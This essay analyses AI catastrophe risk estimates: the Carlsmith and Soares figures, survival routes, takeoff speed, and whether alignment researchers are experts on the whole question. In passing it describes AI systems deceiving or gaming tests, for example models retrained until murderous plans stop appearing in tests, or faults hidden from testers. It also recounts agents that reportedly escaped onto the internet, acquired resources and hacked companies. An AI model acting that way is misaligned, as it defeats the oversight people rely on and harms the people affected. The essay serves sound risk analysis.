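| Chance that life begins on a suitable planet | Expected number of civilisations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10³⁰ | at most 1 in 10²⁰ |
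| 1 | between 0.001 and 10 billion |

A biologist could settle the question for everyone by finding that the origin of life was nearly impossible, but if the biologist found that it was routine, people would still have to ask how often intelligence evolves and how long civilisations survive.

Estimates of AI risk have no factor quite like this. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers put every step at 10% or more. In the biological case, the rare accident gives a specific reason to take a figure like 1 in 10³⁰ seriously, but nobody has offered a comparable reason for any of the steps towards an AI catastrophe. The obvious candidate is a scientific barrier that keeps AI from becoming dangerous at all, but Cappelen and colleagues point out that it would have to rule out more than superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could also threaten humanity if they controlled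 much of the economy and many weapons.

### Every other step close to certain

A factor can also settle the whole if all the others are very close to 100%. Five factors at 95% each multiply to 77%, and five at 80% multiply to only 33%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing advocates of stopping the development of superintelligent AI, hold a view of this kind. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. If that is right, the deciding factor is whether anyone will build such a system, not how difficult alignment is, because the book treats failure at alignment as close to certain.

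Soares had earlier put numbers on a similar view in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Using the three-step version of the argument, he gave an 85% chance that people would be able to build the systems by 2070, a 95% chance that alignment would be hard enough to cause trouble, and a 95% chance that the result would be a catastrophe.

| | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
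|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Disempowerment bad enough to be a catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% |
| Product | 5% | 77% | |

Soares wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected. Proof that alignment was hard would have raised his probability of catastrophe only from 77% to 81%, while proof that the systems would arrive by 2070 would have raised it to 90%. Proof that alignment was easy would have changed it far more, since lowering his probability that alignment was hard from 95% to 5% would have cut the total to 4%.

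For Soares, alignment comes close to settling the question in one direction. Settling it would not resolve his disagreement with Carlsmith, because they differ even more about what misaligned systems would do to the world. In his replies to the review, Carlsmith guessed that no single issue explained their disagreement. He was somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many things, including alignment, timelines, takeoff speed, the world's competence and people's ability to correct mistakes. He therefore had real doubt at several steps where Soares had almost none, and these doubts compounded when the probabilities of the steps were multiplied.

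### How hard alignment has to be

The review also gives a reason to doubt that alignment difficulty is a single fact about AI. Soares expects alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he does not expect it to be the hardest technical problem humanity has ever faced.

Suppose alignment takes three years of work with very capable systems. The leading developers will solve it if they can hold back for five years, but not if a rival will release a dangerous system within six months. A researcher who knew the work took three years still couldn't say whether humanity would fail, because that depends on how long everyone is willing and able to wait.

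Soares expects people to handle this badly. He imagines a company that finds its AI planning to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing in tests, although its aims haven't changed. In another example, a government is already using a copy of the system recklessly, so the developers decide that releasing it themselves is the lesser danger. In situations like these, someone might deploy a system that doesn't look very safe.

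Carlsmith thinks a company that saw its AI planning mass murder would react much more strongly, though he finds the example of the reckless government easy to imagine. He also expects developers to spend years learning about the real problem from sufficiently capable systems and from limited releases. Their disagreement about "alignment difficulty" is therefore partly about how governments and companies behave, and better technical knowledge would settle only some of it.

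### A factor that drives the others

Takeoff speed could affect several steps at once, because a fast takeoff leaves little time to solve alignment, learn from smaller failures or build defences. The figures below are invented to show how much such a factor could matter.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment isn't solved in time | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| If so, the systems cause serious failures | 90% | 40% | 65% |
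| If so, people lose control for good | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| All three | 57.6% | 1.2% | 29.4% |

Someone who accepted this table and learned how fast takeoff would be would need to learn little else. By the table, a fast takeoff is 48 times as dangerous as a slow one, even though the two differ by no more than a factor of eight in any single row.

The table also shows how a list of steps can hide the factor that matters. If fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, the risk is 29.4%, but multiplying the three steps' average probabilities gives only 16.1%. This is too low because the second and third averages don't account for the earlier steps having happened. Alignment fails more often in fast takeoffs, so if it has failed, a fast takeoff is more likely, and the chance of serious failures rises from 65% to 76%. If those happen too, the chance of losing control for good is 70%, not 45%. Multiplying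 55%, 76% and 70% gives the correct risk, apart from rounding.

Soares objects to Carlsmith's method because he thinks a world that has already passed through one or two surprising steps probably has some underlying cause pushing it towards the rest, so the later probabilities should be very high. He suspects that Carlsmith fell into the multi-stage fallacy, because Carlsmith's 5% is between the roughly 1.5% that six steps near 50% would give and the 12.5% that three would give.

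Carlsmith agreed that a good argument should make each such cause a separate step. He suggested three candidates: a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about a lot of things. But he saw little reason for alignment to be that kind of cause. How easy alignment is, in an absolute sense, seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds, so it is a weaker candidate than takeoff speed.

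Concern about speed has grown since then. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that self-improving AI could make fast progress uncontrollable, possibly within a couple of years, and that the world needs much more preparation.

Even so, learning the speed settles the risk only for someone who already knows the figures in both columns. Soares would fill in the slow column very differently from Carlsmith. He thinks the length of the final period, whether three months or three years, matters much less than how well prepared people are when it begins. He also doubts that society would use a warning well. The coronavirus pandemic was a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and he predicted that the world would still not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but answered that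 nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island had produced strong reactions despite being much smaller. He thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that it might, but thought AI was very unlikely to be dangerous enough to kill 50 million people but not everyone.

Progress on one factor can also set back another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but anyone who judged the total risk only by the quality of the safety technology would miss that it also made a ban less likely.

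### When there is more than one route

Every catastrophe considered so far follows a single chain of events. If there are several separate routes to catastrophe, finding that one is unlikely doesn't settle much, because the others remain possible, but a single likely route can be enough to make catastrophe likely overall.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing. Humanity has to avoid all five types: killing intended by a state, by an institution such as a company, by an individual, by the AI itself, and by nobody.

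Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of causing it. The total risk is 23%, and closing one route completely lowers it only to 19%. But if researchers discover that one route has a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total rises to 92%, of which the other four add only two percentage points. An alignment researcher might therefore be able to show that catastrophe is likely, but could not show that humanity is safe without evidence about the other routes.

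The four "survival stories" in Cappelen and colleagues' paper are routes to survival, so the pattern reverses again and a catastrophe requires all four to fail. Two imaginary people in the paper show what this means for alignment. The "alignment fan" gives a technical barrier a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The "cultural plateau fan" gives a ban a higher chance.

| | Technical barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk if alignment surely fails | Risk if alignment surely works |
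|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 43% | 0% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 60% | 0% |

If alignment is certain to work, both people's estimates fall to zero. This apparently strong support for the single-domain claim depends on a very demanding idea of alignment. Alignment "works" only if no extremely powerful AI system has a reason to destroy humanity at any point in the period the paper covers, which is several thousand years.

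It gives several reasons to doubt that this would last. Companies will want AI workers that help them beat other companies, and AI systems may compete with people for resources or resist their control. Even a harmless AI might not solve the problem. If it was interested only in exploring space and left Earth peacefully, its makers would build something more useful to them.

The time horizon matters as much for oversight. If monitoring of dangerous systems keeps the chance of disaster to 0.1% a year, the total risk between now and 2070 is about 4%, but over a thousand years it is 63%. A step that is very unlikely in any given year can therefore be likely to happen eventually. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues add that even ordinary states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years.

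The paper also calculates how confident an optimist must be. Suppose there is at most an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, the optimist must then believe there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will save humanity if the barrier and the ban both fail. Alignment settles the question only for an optimist whose confidence rests on alignment alone.

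### The risk if alignment is hard and if it is easy

Bad news about alignment would settle the question only if humanity couldn't survive anyway. Soares illustrates that possibility with an argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he doesn't present as his own, give humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving. On this argument, humanity has no chance if alignment turns out to be hard. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if not all three conditions hold.

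A short formula covers both possibilities. Let h be the chance that alignment is hard, a the risk of catastrophe if it is hard, and b the risk if it is easy. Then

risk = h × a + (1 − h) × b.

If a is 1 and b is 0, the risk equals h. A catastrophe is then certain if alignment is hard and impossible if it is easy, so a specialist who knows h knows the risk. The further a and b are from those values, the less the risk depends on h.

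| h: alignment is hard | a: risk if hard | b: risk if easy | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 2% | 27% |
| 50% | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% | 46% |

In the first two rows, a large change of mind about alignment more than triples the risk. In the last two, the risk rises thirteenfold without any change of mind about alignment. The total always lies between a and b, so learning more about h can only move it within that range. Someone who knew for certain whether alignment was hard would still have to ask other people what a or b was.

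The published six-step estimates give a rough idea of how much people disagree about a. For each one, we can leave out the alignment step and multiply the other five. This assumes that the chance that alignment is hard doesn't depend on whether anyone can build the systems or wants to. Soares's figures here are the ones he chose quickly for the six-step version, and they give a slightly lower total than his three-step figures.

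| | h: alignment is hard | a: risk if hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 58% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 13% | 5% |
| Soares | 90% | 77% | 69% |

The highest figure for h is a little over twice the lowest, while the highest figure for a is more than 200 times the lowest. If everyone agreed that alignment was certainly hard, the three estimates would be 0.4%, 13% and 77%. If everyone agreed that the chance of its being hard was only 1%, all three would be below 1%. The ratios between them would be the same, but a government might no longer care much about the differences. This is the best argument for asking alignment researchers first, since very good news from them could matter more than anything other specialists know about misaligned AI.

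### What could still go wrong with aligned AI

The last table leaves out b because Carlsmith's six steps cover only catastrophes in which AI seeks power in ways nobody intended. If alignment is easy, such catastrophes are unlikely almost by definition. Alignment can therefore look more decisive than it is, because the estimate excludes most of the dangers that alignment wouldn't prevent.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried participants' median estimate would still have been 2% if experts had accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. This is only a rough indication of how large b might be, because developers might not use the solution, but it suggests that worried people see some danger even after the technical problem is solved.

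Misuse is the most obvious source of that danger. Only one of Critch and Tsimerman's five routes starts with an AI that intends to kill. In three of the others, people do the killing, and an AI that did exactly what they asked would help them. *TASRA* (2023), an earlier classification of large-scale harms from AI, similarly considers whether a system serves its creators' intentions, and allows for systems that serve harmful intentions very well.

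Aligned AI could even make some catastrophes easier to cause. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that reliably obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone if it drastically reduced what humanity could achieve.

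Other catastrophes could happen without anyone intending harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with damage to economic and political institutions that builds up gradually until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even without a takeover. Governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed those people's labour, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply most of what people used to, that reason weakens, even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

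In a 2025 essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen questions alignment as a goal. He thinks the deeper danger is the power that very advanced science and technology would give to anyone who had them. Work on alignment could add to that danger by making AI more useful and speeding up its development.

None of these works establishes a value for b, and many of the dangers they describe might not amount to an existential catastrophe. But the single-domain claim depends heavily on b. With a at 30% and b at 2%, raising h from 20% to 90% raises the risk from 8% to 27%. If b is 20%, the same change raises the risk only from 22% to 29%. A funder who believed the second set of figures would have little reason to treat alignment researchers as experts on the whole question.

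### What a misaligned AI would still need

The value of a depends on whether anyone builds very capable misaligned systems, whether anyone deploys them, and whether they could then take power. Doubt that current models could take power is the main reason to think the risk from them is low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. If any one of these claims were certain enough, it could show by itself that the risk is low.

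Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's own internal version of the report, so it is not an independent measurement of the risk. But it shows that reviewers can reach a conclusion about the whole without settling alignment, because a system's goals matter much less if it isn't capable of taking over the world.

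Events in 2026 are consistent with this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary post about the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recount how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, worked together to acquire resources and hacked other companies. The agents did things their makers had not intended, but they didn't come close to overpowering humanity.

This reassurance will not last if AI keeps improving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Evidence about how the models behave now may not help much later either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers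 most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

Alignment should therefore matter more to the total risk as AI becomes more capable. Suppose b is negligible and h rises from 20% to 90%. If misaligned AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises from 0.02% to 0.09%. If it has an 80% chance, the risk rises from 16% to 72%. People who expect AI to become able to overpower humanity have good reason to treat alignment as the deciding factor, even though it isn't the main reason the risk is low today.

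An answer may be hard to get. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

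## Does the dominant factor belong to a single field?

The second step of the single-domain claim is that the dominant factor is the subject of one field. The six-step model's figure for alignment difficulty depends on how companies decide what to release as well as on how AI systems work, even though the name "alignment research" makes it seem to belong to one field. Takeoff speed also involves more than one field, and so does the model's final step, on whether losing power would be a catastrophe.

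Alignment difficulty explains less of the disagreement when it is defined narrowly enough for one field to cover, and broadening the definition brings in more fields. That makes it hard for any factor to be dominant and also belong to a single field.

### What the alignment step compares

The alignment step compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. Carlsmith's 40% reflects uncertainty about both.

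Doubts about the safe systems mostly concern machine learning. Developers currently search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding its goals. In one OpenAI experiment, two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them, yet the AIs learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because it helped them win. Machine-learning researchers are the right people to ask why this happens and how to prevent it. But a system's behaviour in use also depends on how far its owners limit its abilities and on the barriers, monitoring and incentives around it, which a computer security specialist may understand better.

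Doubts about the dangerous systems are largely about what people will do. Carlsmith expects normal testing to expose many faults before release, unless a system hides them. He also expects public backlash, regulation, legal liability and fear for their own safety to make decision-makers wary. But a very profitable system may tempt them to overrate their control over it, and a reckless company may release a system that a careful one would hold back.

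| Part of the question | What the answer depends on | Who studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Does training produce systems that seek power? | How learning methods shape a system's goals | Machine-learning and alignment researchers |
| Would supervision keep such a system in line? | Monitoring, access controls, physical barriers | Security specialists and safety engineers |
| Would tests reveal the fault before release? | The design of the tests, the system's skill at deception, the testers' independence | Alignment researchers and auditors |
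| Would somebody release it anyway? | Profit, competition, law, differences in caution | Economists, lawyers and organisational researchers |

Suppose developers in two countries train the same system by the same method, with the same hidden fault. In one country, the developer must pay for any damage, and independent testers must approve each release. The other country has no such rules. The system might look worth releasing only in the second country, so the alignment step could be true there and false in the first, even though the machine learning is identical. Incentives are also why Carlsmith's figure is 35% instead of 40% in his three-step version.

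### Several futures in one step

Researchers on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project turned the six steps into an interactive computer model. At a 2023 workshop on the model, participants had trouble with the alignment step. They read "alignment is hard" as meaning that at least one very capable system is misaligned, and that any given system in use has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Other systems could still be aligned under this reading, for example if the leading developers were conscientious and successful while their competitors were reckless.

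The later steps then become difficult to estimate. To estimate the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, someone has to average over very different futures. People might already be using aligned AI to defend themselves, or early accidents might have led to a strong response. A misaligned system might appear without warning and improve too fast for anyone to react, or AI might improve slowly while every system is misaligned. An expert on one of these futures may know little about the others.

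Participants also found a trillion dollars of damage an odd milestone for some routes to a takeover. People might willingly hand more and more power to a system that seems aligned, so that it gains control legally without damaging anything first. It was also unclear whether money spent on defences should count towards the trillion.

Several participants proposed splitting the alignment step into two estimates, one of how likely somebody is to build misaligned systems and one of how hard it is to build aligned ones. Even if aligned systems are easy to build, somebody is likely to build misaligned ones if a few developers don't bother with alignment. An alignment researcher is well placed to judge the difficulty, but the likelihood also depends on how many developers there are and how careful the worst of them is. Participants also wanted the model to be clearer about detection, because a developer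 who finds a fault may decide not to release the system.

### Takeoff speed and the final step

Takeoff speed is just as mixed. Suppose, for illustration, that an improvement in AI takes a year of research, and the improved AI doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, it will arrive in nine months. If the pattern continues, the one after that will take less than seven, and progress will keep speeding up. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, the next will take 18 months, and progress will slow down.

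The speed of takeoff is partly a question about machine learning, because it depends on how much research an AI system can do. It also depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which economists have studied in other industries, and on hardware, because researchers need computer chips to test their ideas. If chips are scarce, the improved AI might raise the rate of research by only 30%. The improvement that would have taken nine months then takes almost 14, so the shortage turns an accelerating takeoff into a slowdown. The AI Futures Project and its "normal technology" opponents could therefore agree about everything in machine learning and still disagree about takeoff.

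Even forecasting when advanced AI will arrive draws on more than one field. Forecasters usually define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, so predicting its arrival means predicting what might delay the automation of an economy. Carlsmith's APS systems need only be better than people at some of the tasks that bring power. The workshop participants noted that researchers disagree about which of these milestones will come first, and that a forecast of one is a poor guide to another.

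The final step, whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, has the least to do with machine learning. Carlsmith treats it as mostly a question of philosophy and ethics, and judging it requires a view about what makes a future valuable.

Carlsmith doesn't find it plausible that sufficiently intelligent systems would all come to want what is right, and points out that a program designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it becomes more intelligent. Some people might hope instead that the AI systems in charge would be conscious and happy, or would partly share human values. Whether they would be conscious is a question for philosophers and scientists of the mind, and whether their happiness would make up for our loss of control is a question for ethics. Alignment researchers could help with the remaining question of how far a misaligned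 system's goals would be from human values.

### How the grouping decides which factor is dominant

How a factor is defined affects both its share of the disagreement and the number of fields it involves. If the outlier Thorstad is excluded, alignment and disempowerment each account for about 25% of the variation among Carlsmith's reviewers on a logarithmic scale. The modelling project suggests reducing the argument to three steps, partly because a long chain can leave out other routes to the same outcome. This version keeps the alignment step, merges the two steps before it, and merges the three after it into "takeover and catastrophe, given misaligned AI". Carlsmith's own three-step version also merges the last three steps, but it leaves out the incentives step instead of merging it with timelines.

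Logarithmic shares can be added, so the effect of merging steps is easy to calculate. The table compares this version with another that moves high-impact failures into the alignment step, on the grounds that alignment research is meant to prevent such failures.

| Grouping | Building the systems | Alignment | Everything after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three steps merged | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| High-impact failures merged with alignment | 22% | 42% | 36% |

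With the last three steps merged, most of the disagreement is about what happens once misaligned AI exists. With high-impact failures counted as part of alignment, alignment has the largest share. The nine people's answers are the same in both rows. (Putting Thorstad back gives alignment 47% and the three merged steps 43%, but that narrow lead depends on one person's very small figures.)

Splitting a step usually has the opposite effect. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, whose totals are 0.4% and 44%, differ most about alignment, which accounts for 34% of the gap between them. If we split alignment in two, as the workshop participants proposed, and the disagreement divided evenly, each part would account for 17%, less than disempowerment (25%) or timelines (20%). Nobody has asked the reviewers for separate figures, though, so one part might account for the full 34%.

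The single-domain claim requires an alignment factor that contains what alignment researchers can answer and nothing else, so its defenders can't group the steps however they like. Merging all six steps would produce a factor with 100% of the disagreement, but that factor would just be the original question. The table's 42% for the alignment factor is generous, since it includes the chance of high-impact failures, which also depends on how governments and companies respond to early accidents. More than half of the disagreement still lies in other factors.

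A factor may even be dominant because it combines several questions. Suppose a risk has five independent factors, four of them simple and all four equally disputed. The fifth is the product of the answers to three independent questions, each as disputed as one of the simple factors. On a logarithmic scale, the fifth factor accounts for three sevenths of the variation, or 43%, while each of the others accounts for 14%. A funder who learned that the fifth factor is dominant would know where the disagreement is, but might have to ask three different groups of specialists about it.

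### Experts on part of a question

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) calls a question "hybridized" if answering it reliably takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which killed most of the dinosaurs, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so someone who knows only the fossils can't do it alone.

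An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgment in another without the necessary competence. The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which didn't work. His case is easy to spot, but Ballantyne thinks hybridized questions, which span more than one field, lead ordinary researchers to trespass without noticing. An alignment researcher who gives a figure for Carlsmith's third step may be doing this, because they understand how AI systems learn but may know no more than a layperson about how companies and regulators behave.

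Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident unless they have a good defence. One defence is knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to add, but this is hard to claim about alignment because regulation and testing affect whether anyone releases a dangerous system.

They might instead have evidence from their own field that settles the matter. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that any superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone could say that the details of company behaviour hardly matter. Ballantyne doubts that such conclusive evidence is common, because it doesn't explain why informed people are still arguing.

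A third defence is that the expert's skills carry over to the other field. Psychological research suggests that skills sometimes do, but often don't. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted more quickly than others when the experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. But people who have solved a puzzle about medicine can fail to solve one about warfare that has the same underlying structure. Skill at reasoning about neural networks may likewise be little help in predicting what a company's board will do.

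Ballantyne sees two better responses. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. The other is to answer only the part of the question that belongs to one's own field, using conditional claims of the form "if the other field shows this, then that follows". An alignment researcher could say, for example, that if developers test their systems in a certain way and wait two years before release, there is a 30% chance that a released system will seek power. Carlsmith's model suits this approach because its figures are already conditional. But someone else has to estimate how likely developers are to run those tests and wait that long.

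The narrower question may also belong to more than one field. Whether free will is compatible with determinism depends on theories about the laws of nature and experiments on people's intuitions, even though it looks like a purely metaphysical question. Similarly, whether training produces power-seeking systems is not purely a machine learning question, because it depends partly on what developers train their systems to do, which customers strongly influence.

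### Neighbours instead of trespassers

DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that trespassers wrong the people who rely on them by abusing their authority as experts, because novices are vulnerable and can't easily tell where the expertise ends. On this view, an alignment researcher may speculate with colleagues about how governments would respond to an AI disaster, but it becomes a problem when a minister receives the same guess as an expert finding. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives a similar case from the pandemic. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs.

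Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, objects more directly that Ballantyne treats fields as too separate. Many fields overlap, so an expert in one is often partly competent in a neighboring one. For example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may reasonably reject a cancer specialist's advice to perform a bone-marrow transplant if the patient can't get the nutrition it requires. Watson compares such experts to farmers with adjoining land, who are welcome on each other's property and may notice a pest the owner has missed.

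This is a good reply on behalf of alignment researchers who work inside AI companies. Someone who has watched a company decide what to release may know more about those decisions than an economist who has only read about them. But in Watson's view, experts have authority only within the overlap. A hospital lawyer has authority on the criteria for brain death, which are part of hospital policy, but not on ventilator settings. An alignment researcher might likewise know how companies treat bad test results without knowing how an army would fight a rogue AI system.

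Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, also think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, as well as having relevant skills and evidence. Their view and Watson's both make it more reasonable for alignment researchers to contribute to questions about companies and governments, but neither supports leaving those questions to alignment researchers alone. Watson's main examples are teams, and studies of team-based medicine have found that it reduces errors by around 20%.

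### Could alignment research come to own the question?

A defender of the single-domain claim can reply that the boundaries between fields move. Haematology-oncology, for example, is a fairly recent medical specialty that overlaps with the study of blood and the study of cancer. By Ballantyne's definition, a field is a set of questions, which can be very narrow and needn't match a university department. Alignment difficulty, with all its commercial and institutional parts, could therefore be the subject of one field if some people have enough evidence and skill to answer the whole question.

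Researchers in a field can also claim a question before showing that they have the expertise to answer it. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne, raises the issue of who decides which field a question belongs to. Alignment researchers may have taken up the question of how hard alignment is because few other people were interested. That would explain why people associate the question with them, but it wouldn't show that they can answer all of it.

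Specialists' training would be one sign that they can answer a question that spans more than one field. Doctoral students in the philosophy of physics, for example, take graduate courses in physics, so they learn both the physics and the philosophy. If alignment research had come to cover the whole of its question, we would expect alignment researchers to study how companies make decisions and how regulators find faults, or to work closely with colleagues who do.

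Results on the non-technical parts would be better evidence. Ballantyne imagines a classical pianist who claims he can play bebop, and says that the pianist should sit down and play. Alignment researchers could predict which faults company tests will miss and which doubtful systems companies will release anyway. If they did this better than auditors and economists, they would have a real claim to expertise on the whole question. Specialists in neighbouring fields might then refer such questions to them, as doctors refer patients to one another.

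The evidence is mixed. METR's reviewers considered the models' abilities, the alignment training and the company's safeguards together when they assessed Anthropic's *Risk Report*, so some people already work across these areas. But respondents to Froolow's survey had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, which suggests that no mature field has settled what the question means. And when Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about what a company would do if it found its AI planning mass murder, they relied mainly on imagined cases and had no established body of research to consult.

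A field can also collectively answer a question that none of its members could answer alone. Watson cites the search for gravitational waves, which involves about a thousand physicists in specialised groups. Nobody could move from one group to another without a long apprenticeship, yet together they can say whether they have detected a wave. If alignment research became like this, a ministry would need the groups' joint answer rather than a prominent researcher's personal estimate. Even a well-chosen panel might struggle at first. Watson warns that panels help little with very new problems, such as the coronavirus in early 2020, when the experts had not yet reached settled judgments.

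If alignment research came to cover testing, commercial pressure and decisions about release, it would cover all of Carlsmith's alignment step, which accounts for about a quarter of the disagreement among the nine people. To cover the merged step that accounts for 53%, it would also have to include weapons, biology, politics and ethics. People who had learned all of that might well be the experts on AI catastrophe as a whole, but they would have gained that expertise by studying nearly every factor.

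## Does a dominant factor make its specialists the experts on the whole?

Even if alignment difficulty is the dominant factor and only alignment researchers study it, they might not know how hard alignment is. A factor often dominates because its specialists disagree about it, and their disagreement is a sign that they haven't yet found the answer.

Alignment researchers probably know more than anyone else about how hard alignment is, but they have had little chance to learn whether their forecasts of its difficulty are accurate. Even a government that trusts them completely about alignment can estimate a far lower probability of catastrophe than they do, because it may get its estimates of the other factors from someone else.

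### Disagreement within the field

When specialists agree but many outsiders reject their answer, as with evolution, the public could end the argument by listening to the specialists. But when specialists disagree, a layperson who trusts the field still has to choose which specialists to trust.

Recent statements by people who study alignment vary a good deal on how likely it is to fail. In Field's survey, safety researchers look united against outsiders, especially in rejecting the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. But it is much easier to reject a claim containing the word "always" than to estimate how likely alignment is to fail.

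In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat failure to align AI as close to certain. Hubinger wrote the same year that most current models were pretty well aligned, though he was very worried about future ones. In 2026, Anthropic and the reviewers from METR disagreed about how confidently the evidence could rule out serious misalignment in Anthropic's models.

These people weren't all answering the same question. The more hopeful statements are about current models, so someone could accept them and still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence. But estimates for the same claim also vary widely. Soares gave 95% for the alignment step in the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, while Carlsmith gave 35%. LeCun is more optimistic than any of them, but he is known for developing AI, not for studying alignment.

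Some philosophers conclude that a field with this much disagreement has no experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, offers a way to avoid that conclusion by distinguishing a field's primary questions from its secondary ones. The primary questions are the ones its researchers most want to answer, such as how hard alignment is. The secondary questions are about the existing evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers think of them. Two people who give opposite answers to a primary question can't both be largely right, but both may have a thorough knowledge of the secondary ones.

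Alignment researchers are clearly experts on their field's secondary questions, so a minister who wants to know what the main arguments are, or which experiments bear on them, should ask one. But the single-domain claim also requires them to be experts on the primary question, because the number that goes into the product is an answer to that question.

### How a layperson could choose between experts

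Goldman asks whether a layperson can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. The evidence could come from the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials and reputation, their interests and biases, or their track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments, because they usually can't check the technical premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick and smooth answers are a weaker sign, since they may come from coaching. This test doesn't help much with Soares and Carlsmith, because each replied to most of what the other said.

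Counting experts works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Let H be the claim that alignment is hard, and suppose two researchers, X and Y, both believe it. The strength of this evidence is the chance that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that both would believe it if it were false. That ratio is the product of two others:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

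The second ratio measures what Y adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, but does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

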